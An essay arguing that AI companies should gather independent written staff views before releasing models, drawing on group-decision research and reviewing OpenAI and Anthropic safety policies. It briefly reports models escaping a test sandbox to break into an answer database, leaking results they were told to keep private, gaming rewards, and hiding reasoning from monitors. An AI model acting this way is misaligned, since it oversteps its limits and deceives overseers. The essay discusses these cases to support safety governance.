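# Collecting independent written dissent from staff before high-stakes AI releases

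## What is decided before a release, and where staff views come in

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of them releases a new model, someone at the company has to judge whether it is safe enough to use. That judgment relies on the work of the many employees who trained the model, tested it, and built the filters and monitoring around it. Some of them may have doubts that never reach the person who approves the release. One remedy is to ask selected staff to write down their views separately, before any discussion, and to require that person to respond. The idea draws on experiments in group decision-making and on the dissent procedures of space, nuclear, drug and diplomatic agencies.

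A release decision here means the choice to make a model available, outside the company or to its own staff, with or without conditions. It is rarely a plain yes or no. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Weeks later, OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In August, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than its best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

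### From test results to approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of the steps that lead to a release decision. It contains the company's rules for risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, it defines two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches Critical poses a qualitatively new kind of danger and requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

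Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer look through attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, or outside assessments.

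If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document matters more. The Safeguards Report lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and an estimate of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions. Its recommendation does not bind anyone. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final choice and accepts whatever residual risk is left. Leadership can also decide without the group, and a committee of the board can review the decision, which the board may reverse. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so details may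 change.)

The procedure depends mostly on judgment. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently". To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, the group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, rather than relying on a test score alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, bases residual risk on the scale and probability of harm and adds a safety margin. In it, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

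Competent people can reasonably disagree about what the same test results mean. *How we measure alignment* describes OpenAI's tests as proxies, since nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. A model may also notice that it is being tested and act accordingly. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly playing to the test, heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models that scored better still tended to do better in use, so the scores were informative. The engineer who built a test may know how informative its scores are for a particular model, but the chief executive almost certainly does not.

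When a test goes wrong, the account of it passes through at least two summaries, the report and the recommendation, before it reaches the person who approves the release. Each summary has to leave things out. Suppose an evaluator suspects that the team stopped looking for a dangerous capability a few days too early. The report might list this as a limitation, or its writer might think it too vague to include. The framework lets employees ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and raise concerns about breaches of the policy, but it has no step in which the people who did the work each write down what they would do.

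Staff concerns can reach leadership without a step for collecting written dissent. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The case is encouraging, but the public account doesn't cover how the researchers raised their concerns or whether others had doubts and kept quiet.

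### Why use by the company's own staff is also a release

The events of July 2026 suggest that a model can be dangerous before its public launch. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* described how OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, cheated on a test of cyber capabilities. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and stored the test's answers. OpenAI had also just pulled back an unreleased model that got onto the internet and posted its benchmark results after being told to keep them private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a new aircraft falling on people on the ground during a test flight.

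The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, but a model can reach more when staff use it for everyday work. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. According to a summary of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk.

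Another, slower danger arises because companies increasingly use their models to write the code for building and checking the next ones. A model that subtly damaged this work, by hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a dead end, could do harm long before it reached customers, as Transformer pointed out.

OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. It applies to significant agents (models that act on their own over many steps) even if only staff will use them, provided they substantially advance the frontier of capability. A company that asked its staff for written views only before public launches would miss the earlier decision to use a model internally, and a model like Anthropic's "Model 2" may never be launched publicly.

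### What an independent written view is

An independent written view is a judgment with reasons, written before its author has seen or heard the others' judgments. "Independent" refers to this timing, so an employee who owns shares in the company and hopes for a quick launch can still write an independent view. An outside expert who has just sat through a meeting on the subject can't, because they have already heard what others think.

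The panel for a release is made up of the people the company asks for their views. A facilitator with no stake in the launch collects, protects and summarises what they write. The decision-maker is whoever has the authority to approve the release, which at OpenAI is the chief executive or a designee. Dissent is a reasoned view that differs from the proposed decision or from the summary of the evidence behind it. Most views may well turn out not to be dissent. This is by design, because everyone on the panel has to answer so that nobody has to volunteer as an objector.

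Asking staff for independent written views is easily confused with several other practices that reveal staff disagreement, including whistleblowing. Whistleblowers report suspected wrongdoing to a hotline, a regulator or the press. They act on their own initiative and usually accuse someone. An independent written view is requested by the company, and its author may believe that every colleague followed every rule and still think the residual risk is too high. A company needs both, because a panel chosen by management is a poor place to report misconduct by management.

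Petitions are public and collective. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed one called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported more than 1,300 signatures on what seems to be the same letter, and described it as a call for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. That many names carry political weight, but they aren't separate assessments, because every signatory endorsed the same text and later ones could know that many colleagues had already signed. The petition also concerned the pace of the whole industry, so it doesn't show what any signatory thought about a particular model at a particular time.

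Red-teaming and outside evaluation differ from the written view in another way, because they produce evidence about the model. Red-teamers attack the model or its safeguards to find weaknesses, and outside evaluators run their own tests. In a written view, a panel member judges what to do about such findings, and red-teamers can sit on the panel. The closest equivalent in OpenAI's framework is a provision that lets the Safety Advisory Group seek independent expert opinions on the evidence before it. These opinions are optional, though, and an outside specialist in biology will not usually know which tests the team dropped for lack of time.

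### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that would power ChatGPT, in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported (in a story also carried by the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by company leaders. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Post, the tests took one week, despite complaints from employees, while Fortune's (2024) sources said they took nine days. The tests were the first major use of the Preparedness Framework, whose original version OpenAI (2023) had adopted the previous December.

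OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to some multimedia features that OpenAI had initially held back, and said the company would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, thought the week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said this was not the best way to do it. He said the team had held rehearsals and had human evaluators on standby in several cities. It had also agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders in April to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if anything alarming turned up. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study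 the results.

None of the people in the story claimed that the model had failed a test, and the staff had expected it to pass. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI made the wrong decision, but better evidence that it lacked a record of staff views. People with first-hand knowledge of the week of testing disagreed about whether it had been adequate. The public learned of this two months after the launch, from a handful of unnamed people whom readers could not question. If each evaluator had written a page on the day the tests ended, the leadership could have seen how many shared the complaint and which tests they considered too thin. The leadership could also have asked them whether to launch the new version or the fallback. Written views would not have given the evaluators more time to test, and with the invitations already out, some might have doubted that anyone would read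 what they wrote.

### The disputes of November 2026

Two and a half years later the disagreement had widened. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release models then in development. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, they were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

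The sources gave two technical reasons. One was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests and can teach it to game the reward and get around its restrictions. The other was that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or offered explanations made to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. According to Mint, the sources described researchers and executives as divided over whether development should continue, so the dispute doesn't seem to have been simply between staff and management.

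OpenAI responded through a spokesperson, who told Axios that its new safety requirements might delay some releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow its work or withhold a release, even at its own expense. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company denied that the disputes exist, nor did either directly address the charge about profit, at least in other outlets' accounts of the report.

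Axios had more than two dozen unnamed sources, so its story probably doesn't rest on one disgruntled employee, and two companies that might have denied the whole story didn't. It is reasonable to believe that serious disagreement existed and that it concerned roughly these subjects. The number of sources is weak evidence of how common the worry was, because two dozen people could be most of those who had worked closely with the unreleased models or a tiny fraction of them. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources may have formed their opinions together, in the same meetings and message threads, which would make their agreement less informative. Readers also can't tell which sources had seen test results and which had only heard about them.

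A panel could supply much of what is missing here. Its size is known, its members have stated what they saw themselves, and their views are dated before the decision. The facilitator knows who wrote what, even if the decision-maker does not. The views could still be wrong, and outsiders would learn of them only if the company chose or was required to publish something about them.

### The procedure in outline

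The full procedure, for one release decision, runs as follows.

1. Choose the panel and put one precise question to it, about a particular model and particular conditions of use.
2. Collect each member's view in writing, with reasons, before any discussion.
3. Protect the authors, by withholding their names from the decision-maker where they need it.
4. Combine the views into a summary that preserves the minority's reasons.
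5. Discuss the disagreements in a meeting, with the written views on the table.
6. Decide, and answer the dissenters in writing.
7. Check later, against what the model did in use, whose concerns proved right and whether the procedure changed anything.

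## Why views are collected before discussion

Asking panel members to write down their views before they talk takes longer than holding a meeting where each person speaks in turn. The main reason to do it is that ordinary meetings miss some of what their members know. People tend to leave out facts that nobody else in the room has, they sometimes go along with a majority they believe is wrong, and they take their lead from whoever spoke first. Experimenters have studied all of these problems, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much can be lost when people speak in turn.

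### Facts that only one person knows

A hidden profile is a group task in which the best option becomes clear only when members share facts that each of them alone holds. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave such a task to groups of four Miami University students, who had to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

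In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, the experimenters distributed the facts so that each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. In some of these groups, the selection also favored B, with each member seeing all four of his good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had all the facts, and the experimenters had warned them that others in the group might know things they didn't.

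Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with scattered facts, only seven (18%) did, and all seven included at least two members who had liked A from the start. So there is little sign that discussion led any group to discover A's merits. In the groups whose facts favored B, 61% of students preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Students with scattered facts also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, but not significantly more of his bad points, which other members of their group could have told them.

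Stasser and Titus give two reasons why a group discussion can miss facts that only one member knows. People argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members of a group know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows.

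The result has held up well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a 2012 analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups whose facts were scattered among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. Larger groups usually talked for longer, but spent more of the discussion on what everyone already knew. The problem doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort or from conflicting aims. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, and most groups still picked the inferior option.

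Hidden-profile experiments show how badly a discussion can go, but they don't measure how often this happens, because the experimenters deliberately choose shared facts that mislead. If the shared facts had pointed towards A, the groups would have chosen him without needing to pool their information. A release panel is most at risk when everyone has read a summary containing the reassuring results, while the troubling ones are scattered among the people who ran the tests. This situation is plausible because a finding that only one person noticed is easy to leave out of a summary.

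Even independent votes can miss facts that only one person knows. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All of them know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each therefore sees two facts for guilt and one for innocence and votes "guilty", although together they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt. A release panel could unanimously approve a release for the same reason, with each member holding a different worry. If the members also write down their reasons, whoever reads them will find all of these worries.

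Someone has to read the written views, though. The students in the 1985 experiment wrote down their preferences and everything they could remember about the candidates before they talked. The experimenters collected these notes for their own analysis and didn't show them to the group, and the discussions still went poorly.

### Going along with the majority

People also sometimes give an answer they know is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People judging alone almost never got it wrong. But everyone else in the room worked for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. On those rounds, participants went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

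In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard proposed that people might conform either to avoid standing out or because they took the others' answers as evidence about the lines. To separate these reasons, they had some participants answer anonymously by pressing a button in a partitioned booth. Conformity fell, but by less than one might expect. Anonymity removes most of the fear of standing out, but a participant who can see that three other people disagree may still wonder whether those people are right.

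Writing an answer down before seeing the others' made a much bigger difference than anonymity did. Participants who did so made far fewer errors of conformity, even when they knew they would throw the sheet away at the end. This suggests that for a release panel, the timing of a view may matter more than anonymity, although anonymity may do more against fear of a superior, which is a separate reason for silence. When Deutsch and Gerard offered some groups a prize for making the fewest errors as a group, participants in those groups conformed considerably more. A team working towards a launch date has a similar shared goal.

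Matching lines among strangers is very different from judging a biology evaluation among colleagues. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) combined 133 experiments of Asch's type from 17 countries. It found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and that it varied between cultures, so the original "third" is not universal. In the American studies, people also conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart. The evidence before a release is much more ambiguous than Asch's lines, which is a reason to expect more deference on a panel, though panel members also have expertise that Asch's students lacked.

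### Following earlier speakers

People may follow others even when they feel no pressure to. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that rational people who decide in turn can end up copying the first few and disregarding what they know themselves. This is called a cascade.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe enough or not safe enough to release, and each panel member has separate evidence that supports the correct verdict with probability 2/3. The members speak in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the earlier verdicts and a speaker's own evidence together leave both possibilities equally likely, the speaker follows their own evidence.

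The first speaker reports what their own evidence suggests. The second does the same, because if their evidence conflicts with the first verdict, the two cancel out and they trust their own. The two verdicts can then both favor release, both oppose it, or differ.

- Both are right, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A third speaker whose evidence points the other way is outnumbered two to one and joins them. So does everyone after that.
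- Both are wrong, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Everyone else repeats the mistake, for the same reason.
- They disagree, with probability 4/9. Their verdicts cancel out, and the next two speakers are in the position of the first two.

Since a disagreement only restarts the process, a long line of speakers settles on the right answer with probability 4/9 ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 80%. On average, fewer than four people use their own evidence before the copying starts, and everyone who speaks after that adds no new information.

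Suppose that nine members write their verdicts separately and the majority decides. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The chance that exactly *k* of the nine are right is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine, multiplied by (2/3)ᵏ × (1/3)⁹⁻ᵏ. This gives 20.5% for five, 27.3% for six, 23.4% for seven, 11.7% for eight and 2.6% for nine, so the majority has an 85.5% chance of being right.

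| How the panel decides | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 66.7% |
| Majority of three written votes | 74.1% |
| Majority of five written votes | 79.0% |
| Majority of seven written votes | 82.7% |
| Majority of nine written votes | 85.5% |
| A long line of speakers | 80.0% |

Nine written votes would thus prevent five or six wrong decisions in every hundred, a useful but modest gain. Five written votes do slightly worse than the long line.

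The difference is much larger when the panel is unanimous. Nine people speaking in turn will all agree whenever the first two do, so their unanimous verdict is right only 80% of the time. Nine separate written verdicts are rarely unanimous, but when they are, they are right about 99.8% of the time. A chief executive who hears nine people say yes in turn might reasonably feel 99.8% sure, when only 80% confidence is warranted.

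Real people behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt used two urns, filled so that a private draw indicated the right urn with probability 2/3, as in the example. Participants drew in turn, announced which urn they thought was in use, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. Participants had no boss to please and gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

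The calculation overstates the benefit of written votes when panel members share evidence, because it assumes that each member's evidence is separate. Members of a release panel will often have read the same report. Suppose that in half of all cases the members all rely on one shared piece of evidence, and that in the other half their evidence is separate. When they share evidence that is right with probability 2/3, they all reach the same verdict, in writing or aloud, and are right 66.7% of the time. The overall chance of being right is then 76.1% for the nine written votes and 73.3% for members speaking in turn. This halves the gain from written votes, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8, and if the evidence is always shared there is no gain. A company that wants the full benefit therefore needs panel members who have seen different evidence, since adding members who have all seen the same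 evidence does not make the panel more accurate.

Cascades also depend on people hearing verdicts without the evidence behind them. If each speaker fully described their evidence, the ninth would know everything in the nine written votes and would be right just as often. A frank discussion could in principle bring out all this evidence, but hidden-profile experiments give reason to doubt that an unprepared discussion will.

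### The vote of the US drug committees

The best field evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker later withdrew. The member voting first on one question said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

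Since the summer of 2007, all members of an FDA advisory committee have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons. They state their votes for the record and explain them only after everyone has voted. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that the FDA made the change because it was concerned that early votes would sway later ones and that remarks made during the vote could change how members understood the question. The votes are still public, which shows that members can vote independently without being anonymous.

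Newham and Midjord examined 10,466 votes on 813 questions, from before and after the change. When members voted in turn, 48% of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% after the change. Members might agree because a drug is obviously good, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate that kind of agreement from copying. They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only around 9% of votes cast in turn were "herd votes", in which a member voted differently from how they would have voted alone. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% compared with 38%).

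A few switched votes can turn a split committee into a unanimous one. In simulations with even prior odds, copying among members raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25%. Simultaneous voting was also more accurate in the model, especially when each member's information was poor. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe how a member would have voted in private.

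*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for much of the same fall in unanimity. Its authors analysed transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings between 1999 and 2016, using software to measure how varied the language of each discussion was. After the change, discussions covered more varied ground, speaking time became more equal, and members asked each other more questions. The authors attribute just over half of the fall in unanimous votes to these broader discussions. They argue that members who know the vote won't reveal what others think have to ask beforehand. If they are right, the voting rule improved the discussion before the vote, which the FDA had not intended.

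The drugs also seem to have turned out better under the new method. Of the drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% (6 of 70) under the old method later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 3.4% (5 of 145) under the new one. Among drugs that had no boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) at approval, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. The committees recommended a slightly higher share of drugs than before, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

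This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Every committee changed its method at once, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. The later drugs had also had less time for problems to emerge. After adjustment for that difference, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not, which is unsurprising with only 11 withdrawals in total.

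Under the same reform, members also stopped explaining themselves in the middle of the vote. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, think observers have underestimated the effect of this second change.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found evidence against herding on an FDA panel on circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. If later members mostly copied earlier ones, we would expect them to be in the minority less often. However, the study included only votes that had a minority, which excluded the unanimous votes, where copying would have been most complete. The result still suggests that speaking order affects votes in more ways than the cascade model allows for.

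The FDA reform is good evidence for hiding verdicts until everyone has committed to one. Its most important limitation for a release panel is that FDA members vote after a full day of discussion, so it doesn't test whether members should write their views before the discussion starts. The FDA's outside experts also don't depend on the agency for their careers the way employees depend on their company.

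### Where discussion improves judgment

A panel still has reason to discuss its views after writing them down. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), another analysis of FDA transcripts, concludes that deliberation made the committees' decisions significantly more accurate. It also finds that changing the rules or membership does not uniformly improve outcomes, so one procedure is unlikely to be best for every committee.

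Psychologists and network scientists have had a similar dispute about crowds. The average of many independent guesses is often close to the truth because individual errors cancel out. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, five times each. Some students could see the others' answers between rounds. Their guesses moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become much more accurate. This is a problem for decision-makers, who would normally look for agreement and confidence.

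Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They arranged more than a thousand people online into groups of 40. In some groups, each person saw the average guess of a few peers, and nobody was better connected than anyone else. The average guess in these groups became more accurate over successive rounds because people with poor guesses tended to revise them more than people with good ones. In other groups, everyone saw one central person's guess, and the group moved towards it whether or not it was accurate.

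Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested face-to-face conversation in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018). More than 5,000 people at a live event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual guesses.

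These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lorenz and colleagues showed that exchanging views reduces their diversity, but a group can lose diversity and still gain accuracy if the people who change their minds are mostly the ones who were wrong. Whether that happens depends on who influences whom. A meeting in which the head of research speaks first resembles the network with one central person. Several small conversations are closer to Navajas's experiment, and their results remain partly independent because the groups don't hear each other.

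These results are also difficult to apply to a release because people guessing a number can move part of the way towards each other, which is often impossible in a vote on whether to release a model. The paper on FDA transcripts cites later work by Becker and other colleagues on a tendency for sequential yes-or-no voting to enlarge the initial majority. The student groups of 1985 also mostly chose whichever candidate had the most support at the start. An exchange that would improve an estimate of how often a safeguard fails might therefore do little to improve the vote on whether to launch.

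People who argue for protecting dissent often appeal to groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's theory that close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve their unity. Janis developed it in 1972 from disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. The theory quickly became famous, but *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* notes that little empirical research followed and that views of the theory often contradicted each other. Critics have also called it too deterministic and too detached from the circumstances of real decisions. The theory may describe some meetings well, but the case for collecting written views doesn't depend on it, because cascades also occur among strangers who only want to be right, and facts can go unmentioned in groups that aren't close.

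### Writing first, then talking

In all three crowd experiments, participants gave a private answer before they learned what anyone else thought, so the successful exchanges followed the order that a release panel would use. The experiments didn't compare this order with talking first, so the argument for writing first also has to rest on the experiments on conformity and cascades. Together, the experiments make a reasonable case that panel members should write down their views and then discuss them. Writing first records what members think on their own, which can't be recovered after a discussion, and still lets them learn from each other afterwards.

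Writing views down first may also improve the discussion. People who are told to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know, according to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of a 2004 research review. But recall alone was not enough for the students who chose between the three candidates. More sharing may not be enough either. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI facilitator got human groups to share more information, but the groups' decisions did not improve. Members probably need to see one another's reasons in writing and then work through what those reasons imply, using a structured method such as Delphi, which uses rounds of anonymous estimates with feedback.

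The commitment that comes from writing a view down protected Deutsch and Gerard's participants from a wrong majority, but it could also make a panel member slower to accept a good argument. The facilitator can reduce this risk by calling the first view provisional, inviting a second one after the meeting, and keeping both as a record of what each member thought independently and what the discussion changed.

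Panel members can read the same test reports, ask the evaluators factual questions, and hear the answers together without losing their independence, as long as nobody says whether they would release the model. The analysis of the FDA transcripts gives this rule for any committee: "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". Shared briefings make members' evidence more alike, which reduces the benefit of counting their votes. But a good briefing is still a better basis for judgment than rumours, provided the form also asks members what they know that the briefing left out.

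## What AI companies' rules now provide

None of the six companies discussed here appears to have published a rule requiring employees to write down their views separately before a release. Anthropic comes closest, because it has to ask for internal feedback on its risk assessments and pass that feedback to the people who decide. OpenAI relies on a small advisory group and leaves other employees to volunteer their views.

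### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The relevant rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them.

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for "comprehensive internal feedback" to identify weak methods, gaps in the analysis, and places that need more evidence or a clearer explanation. It usually asks outside experts as well. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it, including releases, can go ahead. Once they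 have approved the report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

The best feature of this procedure is that the feedback goes to the decision-makers as well as the report's authors. If Anthropic used comments only to improve the draft, the authors could fix the problems they agreed with and drop the rest, and nobody above them would know. Under the policy, Anthropic may use comments to improve the draft but must still pass them to the decision-makers, and the chief executive can't keep them from the board.

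Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which employees it must ask for feedback, whether they answer separately, or whether they can see one another's comments. If they all comment in one shared document, later readers will see what earlier ones objected to and may start to copy them, as people do in a cascade. Employees also start from a draft that should already contain the specialists' overall judgment of the risk, so they react to that judgment instead of forming their own.

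The request is also for comments on the report, not on whether to release the model. An employee might think the methods are sound and the evidence is complete, but the residual risk is still too high. They are free to write this, but they are asked only about gaps in the analysis, and nobody is required to reply.

The board and the trust normally receive the feedback after the decision. However, both must approve the Risk Report if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The policy leaves open whether they get the staff feedback before they vote, although they could presumably ask for it.

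After approval, Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Before July 2026, everyone with that clearance was supposed to get the unredacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because some information might be too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grew. Two hundred readers are far more than a panel would need, but they receive the report only once it is final, and the policy doesn't specify who chooses them. An evaluator who notices a missing test at that point can only ask the company to reconsider.

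### Releases between Risk Reports

The timetable is the biggest weakness for collecting dissent before a release. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it says it won't publish one with each new model. If it publishes a report on 1 August and finishes a stronger model in October, the next report may not come out until the end of January. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the model's release based on the company's risk assessments, but the policy doesn't require anyone to ask staff for feedback first.

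Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses a significantly greater risk from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) or from automated research. The policy's feedback rule covers Risk Reports but not these shorter analyses. A series of modest improvements might never trigger an analysis, because each model's system card, the document that accompanies a launch, includes a risk analysis that raises the baseline for the next model.

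Employees may have been using a model internally for weeks by the time the analysis appears. If no report would otherwise cover decisions about internal use, the next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic made them and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This is a check on the company's judgment, but it comes too late for a doubt to change the decision.

Anthropic has some form of review before internal use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on that process, and it also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a similar individual review from any of the people who tested the models.

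On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait would make it easier to ask staff for dissent before one of the riskiest kinds of internal use, since two weeks is enough time to collect and read a few dozen written views. The news account gives no sign that Anthropic intends to use the time this way.

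### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic also has a channel for staff who suspect that the company has broken its policy. They can report anonymously or under their own names and choose who receives the report. The choices must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. An update in February 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation, according to Anthropic's policy update page (2026).

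Anthropic must promptly investigate each report, act on anything it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on both confirmed and unconfirmed reports. Anthropic must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In the policy, Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting.

People who report a breach get firmer guarantees than people who give feedback on a Risk Report, because someone has to look into their report and record the outcome. But the channel covers only breaches. An evaluator might think a filter that stops 95% of attempts to get advice on weapons is too weak. If the Risk Report gives the figure correctly and the chief executive accepts it, nobody has broken a rule, so the evaluator has no breach to report.

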